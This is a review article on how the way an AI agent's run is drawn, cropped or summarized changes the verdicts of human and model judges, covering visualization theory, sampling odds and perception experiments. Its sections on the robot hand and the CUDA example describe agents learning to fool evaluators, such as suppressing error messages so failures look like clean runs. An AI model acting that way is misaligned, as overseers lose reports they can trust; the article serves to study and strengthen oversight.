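# How the way agent behavior is drawn or summarized changes the verdicts of human and AI judges

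## How a log of agent behavior becomes a picture and then a verdict

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as editing files, running programs or clicking through a phone app. After each action, it reads the result and picks the next one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs ranging from a handful of tool calls (requests to outside software, such as opening a file) to thousands of steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its actions, observations and states in order. Engineers also call it a trace, transcript or log. A judge, either a person or another AI model, looks at the trajectory and gives a verdict on whether the behavior was successful or acceptable.

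A trajectory is a text file, often with screenshots attached. Someone has to decide whether to show it to the judge as a chart, a strip of screenshots, a paragraph of prose, or the raw text. The result is called a rendering, and the term also covers the choices behind it, such as colors, scale and which steps to leave out. The question is whether those choices change the verdict, and if so, by how much and in which direction.

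A log records the agent's behavior, a rendering presents the log as a picture or summary, and a judge bases a verdict on the rendering. Errors can enter at any of these steps, including the first. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by announcing a booking when the database holds no reservation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a web agent was ordering pizza. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. No rendering of that log could have corrected the error, because it was in the record before any rendering began.

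The final step, where the judge gives a verdict, often uses a very plain format. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of model judges, contains slots for the task instruction and the trajectory, followed by a few guidelines, and the judge must end with TRUE or FALSE. Kirgis and colleagues object that a single pass/fail result discards the actions and tool calls that led to it. But a good deal may already be missing by then, because whatever the developers paste into the trajectory slot is a rendering of the agent's behavior, even if nobody thought of it as one.

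### Why records need drawing at all

People draw or summarize logs of agent behavior mostly because the logs are long. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 runs by two coding agents and found an average of 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters per run. One of the agents, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 144,587 lines. The software's graphs of the same runs have about 35 nodes on average, or roughly a thousand lines of log per node. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for evaluators, accepts that reading every transcript in a large set is impractical, and recommends reading some in full and only the start and end of others.

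Human review is also slow and expensive, and a better drawing can speed it up. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about one agent run in a new interface with a timeline and an activity feed, and about another run in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information. They took 90 seconds per question in the new interface and 145 in the dashboard, and answered 93% and 80% correctly. A single score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. Jyu and colleagues report a far larger difference, with 84% correct using their graph and 8% using a command-line viewer. But only five people took part, all used the command-line viewer first, and the tasks (such as finding the run with a command repeated at least 20 times) suited visual search. People in both studies looked up information and did not give verdicts. Still, if the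 drawing limits what people can find in ten minutes, it probably has some effect on what they conclude.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can judge screenshots directly, but the volume of screenshots can be a problem. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, judging one whole run could mean sending hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes, in a single request, and the paper reports success only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Images can also save space. *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drew an agent's text history as an image, which cut its use of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, by more than half while keeping over 95% of its task performance. The models in that study were agents reading their own history rather than judges, but anyone who has to give a judge long logs could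 save tokens the same way.

### Four kinds of rendering

A chart of measurements uses an encoding, a rule that maps counts, times or categories to a visible property such as position, length, area or color. In Graphectory Viewer, a purple node means the agent was locating a bug, and a blue node means it was checking a fix. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws long research runs as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out.

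A storyboard shows selected frames from the run in order. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods for judging phone agents. The methods differ in how they represent the run. One supplies every screenshot, with red dots where the agent tapped. Another checks each sub-goal against the screenshots inside a sliding window, and a third works mainly from text.

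An image of text is the log rendered as a picture. AgentOCR's renderer has settings for font, size, colors, padding and image bounds, plus a compression factor *c* that divides the image's height and width by √*c*. At *c* = 4, a letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to 6.

Written summaries replace the record with prose. In *DigiData* (2025), a project on phone-control agents, a summarization module describes every step in words, and the judge gets these descriptions with the first and last screens. People also see summaries in everyday tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coding agent Claude Code collapses certain calls to outside services into a line such as "Called slack 3 times", and the user has to press a key to see the details. The software company Tessl relayed a complaint that version 2.1.20 of Claude Code replaced the names of the files it read with a count.

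Any of these renderings can involve a crop, a choice to show only part of the record, such as a region of an image or a subset of the steps.

### One run, drawn several ways

In an invented example, a coding agent must repair a failing test in a folder called "billing" without touching anything outside that folder. It makes 40 tool calls: 21 file reads, 6 searches, 8 edits and 5 test runs. Thirty-eight of them stay inside the folder, but call 12 reads a settings file in a neighboring folder and call 27 edits that file. The tests pass at call 40. A judge must decide whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to its permissions.

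A bar chart of calls by type includes the two stray calls in the bars for reads and edits without marking them. A judge can conclude from it that the agent read far more than it edited, but nothing about permissions. A bar chart of calls inside and outside the folder has bars of 38 and 2. On a linear axis that starts at zero, the small bar is a nineteenth as tall as the large one, and a judge might dismiss it as a slip. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, it is about a fifth as tall (log 2 / log 38 ≈ 0.19).

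A colored timeline shows the run as a row of 40 cells, gray for calls inside the folder and red for calls outside. The two red cells are hard to miss. Unlike the bar charts, the timeline also shows that 14 calls separate them, so the agent left the folder, came back, and left again. This doesn't establish that the breach was deliberate, since the failing test may have depended on the settings file, but a judge could well conclude that it was. If the designer colors the cells by tool type instead, the colors no longer show either breach.

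The crop of the last 10 steps contains only calls inside the folder and ends with passing tests. A sensible judge who saw only these steps would decide that the agent finished the job and kept to its permissions, and would be right about the job but wrong about the permissions. A crop made of the first five calls and the last five also misses both strays, and ten calls picked at random miss both with probability (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%.

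The two-sentence summary could read, "The agent repaired the failing test after 40 tool calls, and all tests now pass. Along the way it updated a shared settings file." It could also read, "The agent edited a file outside the folder it had permission to touch. It later got the tests to pass." Both versions are true. A judge would probably accept the run after reading the first and might well reject it after reading the second. The judge wouldn't learn from either version that the agent had read the file 15 calls before editing it.

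### Rendering bias and three faults

Rendering bias is a difference in verdict when the behavior stays the same and the rendering changes. A judge shows rendering bias if it rejects the 40-call run on the red and gray timeline but accepts it on the crop, whichever verdict is correct. Model judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input, so a fair test also shows the judge the same rendering twice and counts only the disagreement between renderings that exceeds the disagreement between repeats.

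The simplest measure over many runs is the net shift, which is the change in the average verdict between two renderings. If a judge accepts 60 of 100 runs when shown timelines and 75 of the same 100 when shown summaries, the net shift is 15 percentage points toward acceptance. An evaluator who knows the size and direction of the shift can try to correct for it.

An average acceptance rate can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. A verdict flip is a change of verdict on a single run when only the rendering has changed. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 15 flip from accept to reject and 15 from reject to accept. The acceptance rate stays at 60% and the net shift is zero, but the rendering changed the verdict on 30 runs. If a share *a* of runs flips toward acceptance and a share *r* toward rejection, the net shift is *a* − *r* and the flip rate is *a* + *r*, so the size of the net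 shift can never exceed the flip rate and is often much smaller. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as judges of short runs in a simple grid world, reports a roughly similar case. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of successful runs both from one composite storyboard and from separate images, but its consistency score between the two was only 0.743.

A judge can also miss a real change in behavior, and measuring only stability won't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues test for it with counterfactual failures. They take a successful run, alter the simulated world so that the same actions end in failure, and check whether the judge accepts the original and rejects the altered run. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent between the two storyboard formats, but it called nearly every run a failure, accepting only 6% of the successful runs in each format. For the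 40-call example, the equivalent test would compare the original run with one in which calls 12 and 27 stay inside the folder. A judge that accepts both runs under every rendering has no net shift and no flips, but it is useless for catching permission violations.

### Keeping the information or dropping it

Who is to blame for a changed verdict depends on what the rendering left out. A rendering loses information if two different records can produce the same picture, because even a patient reader then couldn't rebuild the original record. The bar chart by tool type loses information because the twin run produces identical bars, so no judge could use the chart to tell the two runs apart. The last-10 crop has the same defect. If a judge accepts the run based on that crop, the fault lies with whoever made the crop, not with the judge's reasoning. But if the judge sees the whole log once as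 plain text and once as a legible image of the same text, and the verdicts differ by more than chance, the judge is responsible, because both versions contain the same information.

Real comparisons seldom isolate the effect of what the judge sees. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 computer-use runs, while a hard-coded check of the application's final state matched them on 113. The paper's explanation is partly that the model judge sees only a narrow window of the terminal and has to infer the rest. That is plausible, but the two methods also use different kinds of judge, so the 18-run gap can't be attributed to the narrow window alone.

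Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the rendering in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They gave eight models real coding sessions, either as raw context or regrouped by task with each piece of evidence traceable to its source, and asked which of the agent's decisions a user should check. With the regrouped version, one of the main scores rose for seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose most (from 0.378 to 0.480), while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell slightly (from 0.513 to 0.508). The score measures how well models find decisions worth checking, not their accept-or-reject verdicts, but the results suggest that arrangement affects recent models, some more than others.

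A display can also keep information but hide it from view. Each node in Graphectory Viewer opens to show the full step, and Claude Code shows the detail after one key press, but people often do not look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people check the answers of a web agent running on GPT-4o, a model since superseded. Participants saw a flowchart, a text with citations, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions, always alongside the full trace. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. They went back to the full trace four times with the flowchart, twice with the cited text and eight times with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the percentages reflect task difficulty as well as design. The participants' reasons are perhaps more informative, since several who accepted a wrong answer said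 the process had looked reasonable. In images of text, too much compression leaves the letters present but unreadable.

### Kinds of evidence

Few studies change only how an agent's run is presented and then ask for a verdict, so much of the evidence is indirect. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that redraw the same content for a model judge. Next come tests of judges on real agent runs that vary which steps, crops or resolution the judge sees, and experiments on titles, accompanying logs and written summaries. Some studies ask people for verdicts on recorded behavior, but the behavior is usually that of humans, not agents. Experiments that turn text into images mostly pose questions with known answers, so they measure whether a model can read the picture more than how it judges what it reads. Work on misleading charts and on how people read position, length, area and color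 is less direct still. It can show what a human judge is likely to misperceive in a chart of a run, but not whether the misperception would be large enough to change the verdict. Theory applies to any record and any judge, but it gives only the conditions for an effect, not its size.

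## Theory: faithful pictures and partial views

Theory can show when a drawing or summary makes a wrong verdict possible, or unavoidable, for any judge. Researchers in data visualization have worked out conditions for a picture to be faithful to its data. Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have studied evaluators who see only part of an agent's behavior.

### An equation for faithful pictures

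Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, split making a picture into two steps. A mapping *r* takes the data to a representation, the form in which a computer stores them, and a drawing method *v* turns the representation into a picture. They separate the steps because the stored form has properties that the data lack. For instance, a set of countries has no order, but a file has to list them in some order. For an agent's run, the data are what the agent did, the representation is the log file, and the picture might be a bar chart or a timeline.

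Let *α* be a change in the data, such as moving one of the agent's calls outside its permitted folder. Let *ω* be the matching change in the picture, such as one cell of a timeline turning from gray to red. The two are related by

*v* ∘ *r*₂ ∘ *α* = *ω* ∘ *v* ∘ *r*₁

The symbol ∘ means "after", so each side reads from right to left. On the left, someone changes the data, stores the result and draws it. On the right, someone stores and draws the original data, then alters the picture. The equation has two versions of *r* because designers usually can't control which representation they receive.

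In a good design, a viewer would naturally read *ω* as *α*. In one of the paper's examples, a map of elevations, *α* reverses the sign of every elevation, so land becomes sea. If the color scale runs from blue through gray to yellow, redrawing the map swaps blue and yellow, which is easy to read as a reversal. If the scale varies hue and lightness together, the old and new maps have no such simple relation. The paper derives three principles from the equation, and all three apply to the 40-call run.

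### Same run, different pictures

The principle of Representation Invariance is that the same data should produce the same picture, however the computer stored the data. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call a violation a "hallucinator" because the viewer gets a new impression when only the representation has changed.

*What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) gives the example of radar charts, which plot each quantity on its own spoke and join the points. Reordering the spokes can greatly change the enclosed area. With spokes for the 40-call run's 21 reads, 6 searches, 8 edits and 5 test runs in that order, the shape has an area of 159.5 square units. Swapping edits and test runs makes it 182, or 14% more, and a judge who reads area as activity would conclude that the agent did more. Color assignment can mislead even more. If a plotting program gives gray to the first folder listed in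 the log and red to the second, and the log lists the neighboring folder first, the timeline has 38 red cells and 2 gray ones instead of the reverse.

Strictly, this principle compares two representations drawn by the same method, whereas many rendering choices change the method itself. But Kindlmann and Scheidegger suggest extending it to a method's parameters. Switching the chart of calls inside and outside the folder from a linear to a logarithmic axis then also violates Invariance if it changes the viewer's impression. A hallucinator makes rendering bias possible, though a careful judge might still give the same verdict on both pictures.

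### Different runs, same picture

The converse principle, Unambiguous Data Depiction, is that if the picture has not changed, the data should not have changed either. A confuser is a change in the data that leaves the picture the same. For example, moving calls 12 and 27 back inside the folder is a confuser for the bar chart by tool type. The chart with bars of 38 and 2 shows that there were two breaches, but it looks the same for all 780 possible pairs of stray calls among the 40.

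A confuser sets a minimum error rate. If 30% of the runs that produce the same chart contain a breach, a judge with no other information will be wrong about at least 30% of them. Accepting them all gives a 30% error rate, and rejecting them all gives 70%.

Not every confuser is a defect. Kindlmann and Scheidegger point out that some pictures of fluid flow deliberately ignore speed because their users care only about the pattern. Similarly, the bar chart by tool type is fine for a judge who only wants to know how much the agent read. Removing a confuser can also create a hallucinator, for example when a designer uses color to distinguish lines and the colors depend on the order of the data in the file.

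### Changes that do not match

The principle of Visual-Data Correspondence requires a change in the picture to be as noticeable as the change in the data is important. A jumbler is an important change in the data that the picture does not show clearly. For example, when the number of breaches doubles from two to four on the linear chart of calls inside and outside the folder, the small bar grows from a nineteenth of the large bar's height to a ninth, and the chart is still mostly one tall bar.

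A misleader is an obvious visual feature that corresponds to little in the data. A timeline that colors every edit red shows eight alarming cells for the 40-call run, although seven of those edits were allowed. Side-by-side charts can mislead in a similar way. *Semantic Snapping for Guided Multi-View Visualization Design* (2021) extends the principles to several views, with the rule that designers should encode the same data the same way and different data differently. A dashboard breaks this rule if red means "outside the folder" in one panel and "edit" in the next.

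Correspondence is the least exact of the principles, and the 2014 paper acknowledges that the mathematics for describing correspondence failures is still missing. The equation also counts any difference between two pictures, even one too small to see. To address this, the paper adds a model of perception, *p*, and compares what viewers perceive. For example, if *p* describes color-deficient vision, red and gray cells of similar lightness may become indistinguishable, so the timeline would have a confuser for that viewer. For a vision-language model, *p* would have to describe how the model processes an image, which the paper does not attempt.

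### The odds of missing a violation

Kindlmann and Scheidegger also count a sample as a representation of the data it came from. Two random crops of one run are therefore two representations of the same data, and they can give different impressions. We can calculate how often a crop misses what matters by counting.

Suppose a run has *n* steps, *m* of them violations, and the judge sees *k* steps picked at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) equally likely selections, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A selection misses every violation only if all *k* steps come from the *n* − *m* harmless ones, which can happen in C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ways. The chance of missing them all is

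C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a 40-step run contains two violations and the judge is shown ten steps, the chance that the judge sees neither violation is 472,733,756 / 847,660,528, or about 56%. The judge sees exactly one violation 38% of the time and both 6% of the time. The table gives the chance of missing every violation in a 40-step run.

| Violations | 10 steps shown | 20 steps shown | 30 steps shown |
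|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% | 0.04% |

To get the chance of missing both violations below 5%, the evaluator has to show 31 of the 40 steps. Sampling a fixed number of steps works very badly on long runs. For example, a random sample of ten steps from a run of 4,000 misses both violations 99.5% of the time.

Clustering of violations doesn't affect the chance of missing them all if the judge picks steps independently of their position, but it does if the judge sees one continuous stretch. A 40-step run has 31 possible ten-step windows. If two violations are next to each other in the middle of the run, 20 of the 31 windows (65%) miss both. If they are at least ten steps apart and away from the ends, as calls 12 and 27 are, only 11 windows (35%) miss both. Violations near the start or end are harder to catch because fewer windows include them,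 and the first step appears in only one.

Choosing steps by relevance can raise or lower the chance of including a violation. If a selector draws ten steps one at a time, and at each draw is five times as likely to take a given violation as a given harmless step, the chance of missing both violations falls to 7%. If it is only a fifth as likely, the chance rises to 89%. That could easily happen if the selector looks for steps related to the failing test and ranks a settings file in another folder as irrelevant. Because both stray calls touch the same file, a selector that skips one will probably skip the other.

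*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a selection rule of this general kind. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Several models predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the system showed the pairs on which the predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The instructions told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for large torques from the robot tasks, because a person can't see torque in a video, which makes it a confuser in the algebraic sense.

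### The robot hand

In the calculations above, where violations occur does not depend on what the judge can see. But an agent trained on a judge's verdicts can learn behavior that looks good only from the judge's viewpoint. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

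The camera angle created the confuser, since moving the hand toward the camera ruins the grasp but barely changes the image. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to estimate. This change in rendering corrected human verdicts on the agent's behavior, but it is a single anecdote about a simple agent from 2017, and the post gives no error rates from before or after the fix.

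### Training on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such cases in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the paper's model, each run has a true value, but the human sees only some observations of it. The run's apparent value is the average true value of the runs that the human believes could have produced those observations. Of two runs with apparent values *A* and *A*′, the human prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*A* − *A*′))), where a larger *β* means more consistent choices. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons, training produces the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

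The paper defines two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the human overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, which makes the policy look better. In overjustification, the human underestimates the runs by less, but the policy is actually worse because the agent sacrifices too much performance to make a good impression.

If each state always produces the same observation, a best-looking policy that is not truly the best must show at least one of these faults. A policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for the best-looking policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. *Mitigating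 Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for language-model agents whose evaluators lack the time to check a full trajectory.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The attempt succeeds half the time. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The human sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point.

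With honest logging, a run is worth 11 or −4, so the policy averages 3.5, and the human values it correctly. With errors suppressed, a run is worth 11 or −5, for an average of 3.0. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, which is worth 1. A human who finds the two explanations equally likely values that log at −2. The policy of hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, and training selects it over the honest one, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Training stops favoring the policy of hiding errors only if the human thinks the odds are more than 5 to 1 that such a log conceals a failure.

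A human's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point. But a human who is 90% sure that silence in the log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4, while an openly logged attempt averages −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

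Accounting for what the human can see and believes during training helps only partly. In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy. RLHF with this correction found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the 4.5-point example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the human's comparisons can't show how they value the two cases separately.

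The model assumes that the human holds beliefs about entire sequences of states and chooses between runs by the formula above, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. It also assumes that the agent can't directly tell the human what happened, although real agents routinely write reports. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. *RLHS* (2025) objects that the original model ignores consequences for the user after the interaction ends. The result concerns agents that train on the verdicts. A judge who reviews one finished run can still overestimate it, but the agent has not learned from that verdict what to hide.

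### What the formulas need from experiments

None of this gives a real judge's error rate. The 56% is the chance that neither stray call is in view, not the chance that the judge accepts the run. A judge might refuse to decide without seeing more, or might overlook a stray call that is in view. If the judge notices each visible one only half the time, the chance that both go unnoticed rises from 56% to 76%. Only an experiment can show whether "half" is the right figure for a given judge and rendering. The CUDA example likewise depends on how suspicious people are of a silent log, and its numbers are invented. Kindlmann and Scheidegger themselves rely on experiments about how accurately people read position, length, area and color to determine which visual changes people notice.

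## Experiments on reading position, length, area and color

Most of those experiments follow a design from Cleveland and McGill's *Graphical Perception* (1984). The paper lists ten basic judgments that people make when they read a quantity from a chart, such as judging the position of a dot on a scale or the area of a circle, and ranks them by how accurately people make them. The charts were not about AI agents, but a person reading a chart of an agent's run makes the same kinds of judgments when judging positions in a bar chart of tool calls, angles in a pie chart, or areas in a bubble chart.

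### The 1984 experiments

In one experiment, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments. They said which was smaller, then estimated by eye what percentage it was of the larger. In some charts both marked parts started at the baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others the marked parts sat on top of other segments, so people had to compare lengths.

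The other experiment showed 54 people ten sets of five numbers, each set once as a bar chart and once as a pie chart. Participants estimated each of the four smaller values as a percentage of the largest. Each experiment's analysis covers 51 people, after excluding a few who had not followed the instructions.

Cleveland and McGill scored each answer as

log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8)

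Someone who answers 58% when the truth is 50% is off by 8 points and scores log₂(8 + 1/8), or about 3. Doubling the error raises the score by about 1. The 1/8 keeps the score finite for an exactly right answer, which scores −3. The table converts the average scores back into percentage points.

| Judgment | Average score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Position, easiest bar charts | 1.40 | 2.5 |
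| Position, hardest bar charts | 1.85 | 3.5 |
| Length, easier stacked bars | 2.36 | 5.0 |
| Length, harder stacked bars | 2.72 | 6.5 |
| Position, bars compared with pies | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| Angle, pies | 2.01 | 3.9 |

The last two rows come from the pie-chart experiment, and the paper warns against comparing them with the others. Within experiments, errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions, and about twice as large for angles as for positions. (The paper describes the range for lengths as 40% to 250% larger, but 2.5 times as large is 150% larger.) Errors of about 16 points or more were 5.3 times as common with lengths as with positions, and 7.3 times as common with pies as with bars. These large errors may matter more than the averages to a judge who has to accept or reject a run.

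The full ranking puts position on a common scale first, then position on separate identical scales, then length, direction and angle together, then area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and color saturation. The two experiments tested only position, length and angle. Cleveland and McGill based the rest on their own reasoning and on older research in psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perceived ones. Their follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested area and found it the least accurate of six judgments.

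The top of the 1984 ranking has held up better than the bottom. In *Let's Get Vysical* (2023), Xu, Williams and Wall had 12 students repeat the tasks and found that they judged shading more accurately than curvature, the reverse of the original order. According to *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a re-examination by Stewart and Best suggested that the evidence supports at most four ranks.

### The online replication

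In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the 1984 bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty people judged each chart, at five cents per judgment. The five types of bar chart ranked in the same order of accuracy as in the original experiment. People judged lengths more accurately than the original participants, but still significantly less accurately than positions.

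Heer and Bostock also added pie charts and bubble charts in the same format, so the results are comparable. People judged positions more accurately than angles, and angles more accurately than the areas of circles. Angles were no harder to judge than lengths. In a further test with 108 pairs of rectangles, pairs of squares gave the largest errors. This may be because people compare the sides of shapes instead of their areas, and the side of a square is an especially poor guide to its area.

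The order stayed the same even though the researchers had no control over screens, lighting or viewing distance, so it probably also holds for someone reviewing agent runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Area and Stevens' power law

People don't just read areas imprecisely. They also misread them in a consistent direction. Stevens' power law, named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, relates the perceived size *p* of something to its actual size *a*:

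*p* = *k a*^*α*

The constant *k* depends on the units and cancels out when someone compares two objects, so the perceived ratio is the true ratio raised to the power *α*. If *α* is 1, people see ratios correctly. Cleveland and McGill report exponents close to 1 for length, lower for area and lower still for volume.

With an exponent of 0.7 for area, a circle with twice the area looks 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as large. To look twice as large, it would need about 2.7 times the area. Small circles therefore look bigger next to large ones than their areas warrant. If a designer draws the 40-call run as two circles, one for the 2 stray calls and one for the 38 permitted calls, the small circle has a nineteenth of the area of the large one but looks about an eighth as large. The chart would make the ratio of stray to permitted calls look more than twice as high as it was.

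The size of the distortion varies a lot. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, showed 105 people single squares and asked what percentage of the largest possible square each one filled. The best-fitting exponent was 0.424, so a square with a quarter of the largest square's area would be judged to fill more than half of it. Designers could enlarge the circles to compensate, but Cleveland and McGill warn that exponents differ from person to person, so the correction would be wrong for many readers.

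### Darker, redder and rainbow colors

Color has no obvious zero or direction, so readers supply their own. Schloss and colleagues found in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (2019) that people expect darker colors to mean larger quantities. But when a color scale seems to vary in opacity, people tend to read the more opaque colors as larger quantities. The two expectations agree on a light background but conflict on a dark one, where opacity can override darkness. So if a dashboard shades each step of a run by the number of files it changed, switching to dark mode could reverse which steps seem to have changed the most files.

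In *Is red the colour of danger?* (2014), Pravossoudovitch and colleagues had people classify words and symbols shown in different colors. They found strong evidence that people associate red with danger, but only weak evidence that they associate green with safety, and only with words. A red cell on a timeline may therefore raise suspicion before the judge knows what the step did, while a green one may do little to reassure. If so, the timeline with every edit in red could make the seven permitted edits look suspicious, as well as confusing the judge. However, classifying words and symbols is very different from giving a verdict, and the size of any effect on verdicts is unknown.

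Color also affects whether people notice a step. Lee and colleagues flashed arrays of 20 marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. People detected a different hue about 13 percentage points more often than a different lightness. They did best with area, at 92%, although area is among the worst ways to show an exact quantity. Length, one of the best ways to show an exact quantity, ranked fifth among the other magnitude and hue conditions. These figures are upper bounds, because participants knew which property to watch and the other marks were identical. A gray timeline with two red cells comes close to those conditions, unlike a timeline with a separate color for every tool.

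Researchers have argued longest about rainbow color scales, which run through several hues from low to high. The standard advice is to use a perceptually uniform scale, where equal steps in the data look like equal steps in color. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, describe two experiments in which this advice was at least sometimes wrong. Participants saw four maps of simulated data and had to find the odd one out. In one experiment, they were most likely to find it with a rainbow scale and least likely with a perceptually uniform blue scale. In the other, the rainbow scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but the blue scale worked best when it differed in one small local feature.

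Reda and colleagues explain the rainbow's success by the bands it creates. As values change smoothly, the colors pass from green to yellow to red, and the viewer sees separate regions, which help in comparing overall patterns. But the data contain no such borders, so on a timeline of a long run colored by time per step, the bands might look like distinct phases of work. Reda led both of these experiments, and other researchers continue to find rainbows ineffective, including in a study of diagnosing heart disease from images of arteries. Judging an agent's run is more like diagnosis than like spotting an odd map, so the two experiments don't by themselves justify using rainbows in agent timelines.

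### The same tasks for vision-language models

Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, gave versions of the 1984 tasks to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Llama 3.2-Vision, all since superseded. They conclude that the models beat people on bar and pie charts. On bar charts, the models' average scores ranged from −2.42 to −2.01, compared with about 1.04 for people (lower is better).

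This comparison probably mixes units. The paper describes prompts that asked the models for answers between 0 and 1, whereas people had answered in percentages. An error of 8 percentage points scores about 3, but the same error written as 0.08 scores about −2.3. If the models did answer on the 0-to-1 scale, their average errors on bars were 8 to 28 points, compared with typical human errors of about 2. On grouped and stacked bars their average errors were 17 to 29 points, compared with typical human errors of 2 to 5 in Heer and Bostock's replication. The units do seem to match for pairs of bars with and without frames. The models' error scores there were 1.0 to 1.9 and people's were 3.4 to 4.0, so the models seem to have been more accurate on that task.

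The accuracy of models from that period also depended heavily on the kind of chart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew 1,000 small data sets as 14 kinds of chart and asked ten kinds of question about each. GPT-4o answered 85% correctly from bar charts with printed values and 69% from pie charts of the same data. When a chart used only one visual property to show values, accuracy fell to 41% for position, 23% for size, 21% for color and 18% for length. Position came first, as it does for people, but length came last. Accuracy was 53% for bars that combined length, size and position, and it fell to 28% when color was added as a fourth cue to the same values, though a human designer would expect a redundant cue to be harmless.

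Results from 2026 show progress on some tasks but not all. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) reports overall accuracy between 49% and 86% for four models. All four were relatively weak on pie charts and stacked bars, and the Claude model scored 47% on pies. *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (2026) tested how well models estimate probabilities from several kinds of picture. Their average error on bar charts was 0.078, or about 8 percentage points, and they consistently underestimated probabilities shown as circles or triangles.

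Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, showed GPT-5.5 one mark, let it assign any number, then showed it a second mark and asked for a number on the same scale. They ran 48 trials for each of 12 visual properties, without legends or axes. For length, area and angle, the exponents relating the model's numbers to the actual sizes were between 0.985 and 1.001. GPT-5.5 therefore rates a circle of twice the area as almost exactly twice as large, so the bubble chart that exaggerates the breaches for a person would not exaggerate them for this model.

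Color produced the largest errors. On a standard gray scale where darker meant more, GPT-5.5 tended to give lower numbers to darker squares, the opposite of the human tendency. It seems to have treated the shade as a computer's gray level, in which black is 0 and white is 255. Yang and Chen recommend always giving the model a legend, though they did not test how much a legend helps. They tested only one model, which has since been superseded. Still, a human judge and a model judge looking at the same shaded timeline without a legend could reach opposite conclusions about which steps were busiest.

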